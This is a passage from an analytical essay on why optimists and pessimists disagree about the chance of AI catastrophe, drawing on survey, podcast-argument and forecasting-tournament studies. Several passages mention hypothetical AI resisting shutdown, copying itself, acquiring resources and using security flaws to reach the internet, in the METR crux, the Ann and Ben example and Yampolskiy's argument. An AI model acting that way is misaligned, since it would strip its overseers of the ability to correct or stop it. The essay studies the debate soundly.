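People's camp is also likely to affect whom they trust. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends against deferring to mainstream AI experts because many of them pay little attention to the arguments about risk. A sceptic could answer that superforecasters have excellent records and mostly give low estimates. Both reasons are sensible, but they lead to vastly different p(doom)s. The dispute is mostly factual, since it depends on whose judgments are likely to be accurate, but nobody can check anyone's record on human extinction.

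Selection clearly affected the institute's study, because the organizers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. The concerned participants were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people consider AI risk a priority. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. In Field's survey, most of the AI safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their similar answers may reflect that fellowship as well as the profession.

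Temperament might influence which side people take before they have heard any arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its study spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned participants, which suggested that the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. The institute presented these impressions, which were about 22 people, as ideas for further research.

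A commenter on the institute's summary suspected that the concerned group had stronger motives for bias. If people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and giving that up would hurt. Superforecasters would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter allowed that superforecasters might have biases of their own. One might be a reluctance to accept dramatic predictions, since they have built their reputations partly on not getting carried away by them. A motive for bias shows only that a person might be biased. It would be a mistake to lower a safety researcher's p(doom), or raise an engineer's, without evidence of how much the motive affected it.

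### Democrats and Republicans on AI

So far the camps don't seem to be extensions of the American political parties, so the experiments on partisans apply to them less directly. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of people in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Concern about the speed was bipartisan, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI. A Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 asked about something closer to p(doom) and found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

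President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If Republicans took their opinions about AI mainly from him, fewer of them should be worried about its speed. But concern can be bipartisan, with most people in both parties worried, even if one party is much more worried than the other. Party loyalty could also become more important as candidates campaign on AI.

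People can think AI is developing too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. The polls therefore give little reason to think that party loyalty explains public worry about AI. But they can't show whether doomers and accelerationists exaggerate their p(doom)s, because these groups make up a tiny part of the public.

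### A test for p(doom)

None of these studies directly tested for expressive responding on p(doom). The American experiments covered economic statistics and political rumours, and the surveys of AI experts didn't compare their public statements with their anonymous answers.

Such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people from AI safety organizations, AI companies and universities, and ask them all for the probability of the same event, such as AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if governments adopt no new policies. They would tell a randomly chosen half that their answers would appear online beside their names, and promise the other half anonymity. Everyone would have to accept either arrangement before learning which applied to them. Otherwise people with embarrassing opinions could drop out of the public half, and the two halves would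 no longer be comparable.

Suppose the median safety researcher said 30% in public and 20% anonymously, while the median sceptic said 0.5% in public and 2% anonymously. The camps would differ by a factor of 60 in public but only 10 anonymously, so much of the public disagreement would come from people adjusting their answers for an audience. If the public and anonymous answers were about the same, it would be harder to explain the gap between the camps that way.

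Anonymity alone wouldn't rule out expressive responding, because people can enjoy supporting their side even when nobody is watching. The partisans in the American surveys gave biased answers even though they had no friends watching. Half of the people in each group should therefore also read an appeal for accuracy like the one from 2008.

Researchers would have to follow people as they joined a camp to separate the remaining explanations. An AI safety fellowship could ask every applicant for a p(doom) and ask again a year later. If applicants already had much higher estimates than similar students who hadn't applied, selection would explain at least part of the cluster. If estimates then rose more among applicants who narrowly got in than among those who narrowly missed out, the fellowship itself would probably have changed some minds.

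The fellows might have learned good arguments, deferred to better-informed colleagues or started to think like their new friends. To find out how much they were deferring, researchers could show them estimates from people they respect. Some fellows would see estimates made independently, and others would see a different set in which most people had copied one person. Both groups would be told truthfully how their estimates were made. Fellows who were deferring sensibly would give the copied estimates much less weight, while those who mainly wanted to agree with the group would move towards either set.

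## What optimists and pessimists disagree about in their arguments

People who argue publicly about AI usually give reasons as well as a probability of catastrophe, and those reasons may show where optimists and pessimists disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to extract arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. Its interviews often last two or three hours, and the guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. The researchers posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026 with more episodes and newer models.

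In the first version they examined the disputes over extinction and over jobs, and concluded that "neither involves significant disagreements on moral values". If they are right, much of the argument about AI risk comes from differences in belief.

### Taking an argument apart

Truong and colleagues treat an argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and sort the premises into five types. The examples come from their extracts:

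- **Factual:** how things are or were. Yann LeCun says that social species have a hardwired desire to dominate.
- **Forecast:** what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- **Causal:** what brings something about or prevents it. Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an AI system able to find security flaws could use them to reach the internet.
- **Definitional:** what a term covers. The investor Marc Andreessen counts claims that nobody can test as speculation, not science.
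- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad. The investor Ray Dalio's argument assumes that inequality of education is a serious harm.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked on each interview separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their output and made the final decision. The models summarized only what Fridman's guest said about AI and broke the summary into conclusions and premises. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, which the models labelled by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

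The researchers paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, then dropped 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182. For each pair, they used models to assess whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to identify the premises on which the two arguments clashed. The researchers call these premises divergences.

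The next step used the models to predict whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and about whether developers will have time to fix its faults. If agreeing on the first question would settle the second, the first is a root divergence and the second is derivative. This resembles the convergence test, except that the answer comes from a language model's prediction, not from the speakers.

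### Extinction, jobs and companionship

The revised study compares the debate about existential risk with two others, about jobs and about AI's effect on human relationships, including AI companions. The percentages below are averages across the pairs in which the models could find a divergence.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagreed | 7,526 of 9,182 | 869 of 2,358 | 265 of 1,030 |
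| Causal roots | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual roots | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional roots | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about companionship. People who sound opposed about jobs or companionship are often talking about different things.

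About a sixth of the premises in the arguments about existential risk were evaluative, and so were about a sixth of the divergences. The speakers therefore clashed over values about as often as expected from how often values came up. But only 11.1% of the roots were evaluative, because the models classified many of these clashes as ones that would end if the speakers agreed about something else. Stevenson would have called those clashes disagreements in attitude rooted in belief.

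The jobs debate was mainly about forecasts, especially whether AI will create new work for people, as earlier technologies did, or do the new work itself. Values mattered much more in the debate about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cited a finding that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman preferred real human interaction and didn't dispute findings of that kind. The models classed all three divergences between Kuyda and Huberman as evaluative.

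The root of a disagreement matters if some kinds of disagreement are easier to resolve than others. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, asked 475 Americans about two fictional managers who disagreed over a daycare centre or a technology for cutting emissions. Participants thought agreement was less likely when the managers differed about moral duty than when they differed about what the proposal would achieve. But two earlier experiments by the same researchers did not find this difference overall, and all three measured what participants expected, not whether anyone reached agreement.

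### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Truong and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that developers will build systems about as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades by refining their designs. He also argues that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them, and that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.

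Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to create the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it modified itself. A person whose account is hacked can get a new password, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

The models found seven divergences between the two arguments and classed three as roots:

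- Will AI develop gradually and manageably, or modify itself beyond control? (forecast)
- Could good AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible? (causal)
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to a risk that allows no second chance? (factual)

They traced the other four disagreements to the first root. These are about whether guardrails added step by step can keep AI safe, whether developers can guarantee that it will obey, whether more capable systems are also safer, and whether turbojets or perpetual motion machines are the better analogy.

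The first root of the disagreement combines two questions, how fast AI will improve and whether people can control it. Optimists and pessimists who agreed on speed might still disagree about control. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy grants that developers may do a good job with the next few models and that defenders can "keep up for a while", but he thinks they can't do so indefinitely. Speed matters to part of his case, since he also describes a model that becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run, before anyone tests it. But even if he expected slow progress, he could still reject LeCun's guardrails.

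The other two root disagreements aren't clearly independent either, because in both of them a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. LeCun presumably agrees that extinction is irreversible, but he disputes that an AI failure would cause extinction before anyone could respond. If they agreed on this, both disagreements might be resolved.

Yampolskiy's most direct reply to LeCun is missing from the extracted argument. Fridman read out LeCun's claim that people build AI and so control its risks. Yampolskiy answered that developers now grow a model like a plant they water, then spend years discovering what it can do. Their disagreement fits the first version of Truong and colleagues' summary, which described the extinction dispute as one about design and emergence. Optimists think designers can largely determine how an AI system behaves, and pessimists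 expect it to develop properties nobody anticipated.

Truong and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. This is an inference, since neither extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, but it is surely correct. The two could still accept different amounts of risk. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could consistently hold both views. Whether they would proceed at 2% would depend on their action threshold, which can vary widely among people who all call extinction unacceptable.

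### Whether the dispute is about beliefs

Disagreement about the danger of AI is, unsurprisingly, mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions are both beliefs about AI, and neither is a recommendation about what to do, where values would matter most.

Two pairs of arguments from the jobs debate include a conclusion about policy. In one, Dalio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both expect automation to displace workers, but Dalio concludes that automation is an emergency that requires a serious plan, while Altman concludes that the transition is no cause for concern. They have four root disagreements. Two are causal, such as whether new jobs will appear without government help, and two are evaluative, such as whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for emergency action.

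The economist Paul Krugman thinks a universal basic income isn't warranted because robots aren't taking all our jobs, and says he might reconsider if they were. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he names a belief that could change the policy he supports. The models traced his disagreement with the investor Kai-Fu Lee only to a factual difference and a difference in forecasts. Lee's conclusion was about which jobs AI will displace, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two disagree about a basic income.

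The figure of 11.1% is the average share of roots that are evaluative, not the share of disputes that have an evaluative root, which could be higher. If every pair had two roots, as many as 22% of the pairs could have one evaluative root. The speakers in those pairs would still have something to disagree about after settling every question of fact.

### Values that go unstated

Speakers often leave their values unstated. In the six pairs that Truong and colleagues print in full, the models had to supply 7 of the 12 evaluative premises, compared with 13 of the 84 other premises. People rarely bother to say that destroying society would be bad. But they may also leave out values they disagree about, such as how much danger they would accept for a cure for cancer. A model that adds only what the argument needs may not supply those values.

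In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy argued with Fridman about acceptable risk and who may impose it. Yampolskiy asked whether anyone would introduce cars today if they knew that cars would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the actual number of deaths at 30,000 to 40,000 and thought that most people, thinking rationally, would accept it for the benefits. Yampolskiy replied that nobody knows how many people AI would kill, and that developers would be experimenting on eight billion humans without their consent. None of this exchange appears in the argument that the researchers compared with LeCun's. Their method leaves out what Fridman says, so it could not have recorded a disagreement between guest and host.

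Not all guests assume that extinction is equally bad however it happens. One optimistic argument in the study's catalogue is that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because AI might go on to do something interesting with the universe. Truong and colleagues grouped the arguments about existential risk under five questions and describe two as partly about values or standards: whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, and whether precaution is premature or overdue.

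Whether a disagreement counts as factual or evaluative also depends on how one classifies disputes about evidence. When a label was unclear, Truong and colleagues classified disputes as evaluative if they were about whether a probability estimate is a valid ground for belief or action, including one between the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom. Yet the models labelled as factual a dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky over whether arguments for existential risk are testable. The researchers acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Relabelling the few unclear cases would barely change the percentages, but the ordinary cases may contain the same ambiguity.

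### Stated reasons and real ones

The reasons people give for a view may not be the reasons they hold it. Koçak and Puranam acknowledged in the 2023 paper that people may be unable to identify what drove their behaviour. Someone who wants AI development to continue because they enjoy building it will probably argue on a podcast that the risks are manageable. The argument extracted from the podcast would contain only causes and forecasts, and correcting these might just lead the speaker to find others.

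Onlookers may also be too quick to attribute a disagreement to beliefs about causes. When Koçak and colleagues told participants only that the two managers had different views, participants rated disagreement about consequences as a more likely source than disagreement about values (3.94 versus 3.50 on a five-point scale). Language models seem to share this tendency. Truong and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that models diagnosed the source of a described conflict nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed it to causal beliefs.

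Such a bias could make the existential-risk debate look more factual than it is, but it can't easily explain the contrast with the companionship debate, where the same models classed almost 30% of the roots as evaluative. The comparison between debates is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### How much the numbers can bear

The 7,526 disagreements come from 193 conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions and recalculating the results. Evaluative premises were still rarer among the roots than among all premises, by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 7.9. Truong and colleagues did not resample by guest, so a guest who supplied several conclusions still counted several times.

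Fridman's guests aren't a random sample of people with views on AI. In the first version's data, about 88% of those discussing AI risk were men, and more than 60% were academics or industry executives. Most of the pairs had never argued with each other, and some spoke years apart. Dalio's interview came more than 300 episodes before Altman's, so some of the apparent disagreement about the present may reflect changes in the world between recordings.

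The models' answers also sometimes differed from one another. In the existential-risk debate, the first two models found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same type in 85% of cases. In 72.5% of cases, both matched the final decision about whether a divergence was a root.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they started from the models' summaries, so they would not have noticed a value that a summary had left out, and they did not check the classification of roots. The extraction can also change considerably between versions. In 2025 the models extracted an argument with 12 premises, four of them unstated, from LeCun's interview. The 2026 version of his argument has 15 premises, all stated.

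Truong and colleagues reply to some of these concerns by limiting their claims. They say they describe the arguments people express, not everything in their minds, so they need to assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. They defend their choice of podcast by saying that its guests influence what many other people think. They also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's study of concerned participants and sceptics as support.

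These replies are reasonable, but they don't establish that the dispute is about beliefs. The study gives good evidence that prominent optimists and pessimists defend their views of the danger mainly with different causal claims and forecasts. It gives much less evidence about what would happen to their policy preferences if they agreed on those claims and forecasts.

Truong and colleagues also warn that the dispute may become one of group identity. They hope that showing people where their arguments diverge will help, but they mention an experiment by Guilbeault and others in which this seemed to backfire. Participants became less open to the arguments of someone who disagreed with them after learning that this person also had a different way of thinking. Truong and colleagues suspect that participants came to see the person as a member of a different group. If so, telling LeCun's and Yampolskiy's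 supporters which questions divide them may be safer than telling them that optimists and pessimists think in different ways.

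## How far answering factual questions would close the gap

If optimists and pessimists differ mainly over causes and forecasts, as the podcast study suggests, then answering the right factual questions should bring their p(doom)s closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by how much. In April and May 2023 its researchers asked the study's 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants how they would change their p(doom)s if they learned the answers to particular questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), reported that the two groups barely converged. Over eight weeks the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025.)

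The researchers considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, disagreed about what would happen by 2030, disagreed about what would happen in the longer run, or had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Permanent rule by AI over a large and prosperous population would not count. But the definition doesn't explain much of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

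The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

Some of even this small convergence came from outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

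Misunderstanding had seemed a likely explanation after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters also failed to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months. In the 2023 study, however, both groups could summarize the other side's best arguments well. A reader of the institute's summary did notice that the sceptics, when summarizing the case for concern, left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. That may matter, because the sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

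### How much an answer is worth

To compare cruxes, the researchers needed a way to measure them. Call the catastrophe U and a possible crux C. The value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to reduce their uncertainty about U. If uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

then the value of information is

H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

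H is zero when a person is certain and highest when p is 50%. The most valuable possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, so the researchers also expressed each crux's value as a percentage of that question's value.

The value of discrimination is the amount by which two people's disagreement about U should shrink, on average, once they both know the answer to C. The value is negative if the disagreement should grow instead. Since the two people usually disagree about how likely the answer to C is to be "yes", the researchers combined their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds.

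Suppose Ann puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, Ben puts it at 0.1%, and the crux of their disagreement is whether AI systems will be resisting shutdown by 2030.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 60% | 5% | |
| p(doom) now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| p(doom) if "yes" | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| p(doom) if "no" | 5% | 0% | 5 points |

Ann's and Ben's current estimates are weighted averages of their conditional estimates. Ann's is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, and Ben's is 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%. The question has 11% of the maximum value of information for Ann and 38% for Ben.

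A "yes" would worry both of them more but widen the gap to 28 points, while a "no" would narrow it to 5. Measured as a ratio, though, a "yes" brings them much closer, since Ann's estimate would be 15 times Ben's instead of 200 times. (The study used a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which would become infinite if Ben reached exactly 0%, so percentage points are easier to use here.)

Ann and Ben also disagree about whose estimate will change on average. Ann expects her own estimate still to average 20% after the answer, as it must if her probabilities are consistent, and Ben's to average 1.2%. Ben expects his own to average 0.1% and Ann's to fall to an average of 6.25%. The expected gap is 18.8 points under Ann's probabilities and about 6 under Ben's. The study's method would give "yes" a combined probability of 22%, which makes the expected gap about 10 points, half its present size.

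A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less disagreement over action. Suppose Ann and Ben had the same values and both would stop AI development if they put the risk above 1%. A "yes" would widen the gap but end their dispute, because Ann's 30% and Ben's 2% are both above the threshold. After a "no", the gap would be smaller, but they would still disagree, because Ann would be at 5% and Ben at 0%. If their shared threshold were 10%, they would disagree after a "yes" and both want to proceed after a "no".

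### The best crux and what it would change

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four.

The crux expected to produce the most convergence was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants estimated the probability that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

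Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated its effect with the median pair, a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned participant they called Yael. Blake's p(doom) was 0.2% and would stay about the same whatever the answer. Yael's was 22.9%, and would rise to 30.5% after a "yes" or fall to 19.4% after a "no". The gap between them, 22.7 points, would therefore widen to about 30 or narrow to about 19. Given a combined 22% probability of a "yes", the researchers expected the gap to shrink by 5.35%, or 1.2 points. That percentage comes from their logarithmic measure. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives a reduction of about 1 point.

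Much of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants, who would become less worried if several more years of progress passed without anyone finding these capabilities. The median sceptic's p(doom) would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the answer were "yes", but they thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

The two groups' medians for several cruxes show how differently they would react. Before considering any crux, the medians were 25% and 0.1%.

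| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Concerned: p(doom) if it happens | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: p(doom) if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
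| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

Both groups gave a 5% chance that alignment would be solved in theory. Such a solution would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. Each group's most informative questions included whether its own peers would change their minds, but the two sets of questions otherwise didn't overlap. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

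Some questions that people often argue about turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their p(doom) after learning whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

Resolving one crux, whether the named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, would probably widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds. Another sceptic, Gus, saw no reason to follow researchers who "seem to think very differently to me".

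### What the small effect does and doesn't measure

The 5% figure is the average effect of answering one question by 2030, when most of the period up to 2100 will still lie ahead. It doesn't mean that only 5% of the disagreement is factual. Several answers together could have a larger effect, but the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations. Adding up the individual effects wouldn't give the combined effect, because the questions overlap. For example, an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown is probably also good at writing software.

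Arithmetic also limits how much the sceptics could expect their estimates to change. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If sceptics expect little change, that is therefore partly because they start low, and it needn't be a sign of a closed mind.

The participants' conditional estimates were also unstable. The concerned group answered two versions of a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in separate events. Its median p(doom) was 37% after about ten minutes' thought on one version and 17% after about an hour on the other, and its starting point lay between the two. With only 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of most cruxes means little.

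### The hope behind double crux

These results are discouraging for double crux, a technique for resolving disagreements taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organization that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first if they turned out to be wrong about the second. They can then investigate the second claim together instead of defending their conclusions.

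Rosenberg and colleagues gave an example that comes close to this ideal. Alice puts extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will nearly agree.

The 22 participants found no question like that. The institute suggested this was to be expected, because if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, people "would already disagree less". But a single question would resolve Alice and Bob's large disagreement, and they still disagree because neither can find out the answer before 2030. The study found that these participants' beliefs about AI didn't depend on one shared question in this way.

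People can benefit from double crux even if they still disagree at the end, as they can from other collaborations between opponents. In the survey of scholars described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of them had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

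A dispute over action may also have cruxes largely unrelated to p(doom), such as whether other countries would join a pause. Some sceptics in the study were already worried enough to want a serious response. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That person could agree with Yael about what to do without either of them changing their estimate. Others may not have shared this view, and the researchers were looking for cruxes about the probability, not about policy.

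### Similar totals over a thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, AI halving the population, and AI lowering average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
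| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because medians don't have to add up.)

The sceptics' 7.6% for this century is more than 60 times their probability of an existential catastrophe, so they did not expect AI to be harmless. Their median probability that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse by 2100 was 4%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%. The groups disagreed most about AI causing extinction without human misuse. The concerned group's median probability that AI would do so intentionally by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%.

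The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by the end of the century. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need humans, that AI would take longer to master physical work, and that people might decide not to deploy it widely.

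People who agree on the total probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what to do now. Someone who expects the danger mostly after 2200 can reasonably think that several generations of researchers will have time to deal with it. They might oppose a pause today even if they agree with someone who expects catastrophe within 20 years about how likely and how bad it is. When the danger will arrive is a factual question, but few people can wait for the answer before choosing a policy.

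### Why shared evidence can leave people apart

Two people can respond consistently to the same evidence and remain far apart because they started with different probabilities. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a credence, a person multiplies their odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Ben's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. If they both learn something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, Ann should move to 71% and Ben to 1%. Evidence strong enough to bring Ben up to Ann's original 20% would have to be about 250 times as likely in such a world, and it would move Ann to 98%.

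In principle, people should disagree less once they know each other's opinions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people who started from the same probability can't disagree about it if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The participants in the 2023 study could see the other group's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of these conditions failed. They may have started from different probabilities or doubted each other's reasoning, as Gus did.

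People also disagree about what evidence means. Some participants thought that explosive economic growth would show that developers can control powerful AI, and others thought it would be a warning of dangerous AI to come. The concerned group was divided even about the METR crux. If evaluators found dangerous AI, some would be more worried because it had arrived early, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it.

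The institute traced much of this to worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both observations are correct, but the groups disagree about which is the better guide to AI, and more historical data of either kind wouldn't settle that.

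They also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 0.1%. If each has a 72% chance, it is nearly 20%. A moderate difference at every step is enough to produce a gap as large as Ann and Ben's. The estimate also depends on whether people think the steps are needed for extinction or for survival. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a 72% chance, the probability of doom is about 80%.

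Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this was really a difference in worldview. One suggested that anybody predicting a break with history has to offer a longer argument, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Another accepted this but pointed out that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. A third asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading. Researchers could check this, and could also check whether people who trust long arguments make more accurate forecasts. The institute lists both questions as possible future research.

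These are still differences in belief. But the convergence test is about what people would do if their credences became equal, and evidence may not make them equal for a very long time.

### The forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament offers a partial check on whose judgment to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

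These four tests all reflect one surprise, that language models improved much faster than expected. Counting them as a single test of average strength favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 or so that four independent tests would give. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whether high or low p(doom)s are more credible.

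In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but he expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

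"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other benchmarks, but they underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 points.

Faster progress should matter to the sceptics, because some of their reasons for a low p(doom) were about time. James, a sceptic, said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Yet participants' answers suggest that even very surprising progress wouldn't change their p(doom) much. When one of the 33 quick questions asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics' median probability was 20% and the concerned group's was only 10%. By October 2026 AI had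 solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd, although the median researcher in a large survey in December 2024 hadn't expected it to solve one of the great unsolved problems until about 2054. In 2023 the median sceptic had said that a "yes" to the mathematics question would put their p(doom) at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant had said 20%.

People may predict their own reactions badly. A sceptic who considers one breakthrough in isolation might think it irrelevant to extinction, but after several might wonder what else they had misjudged.

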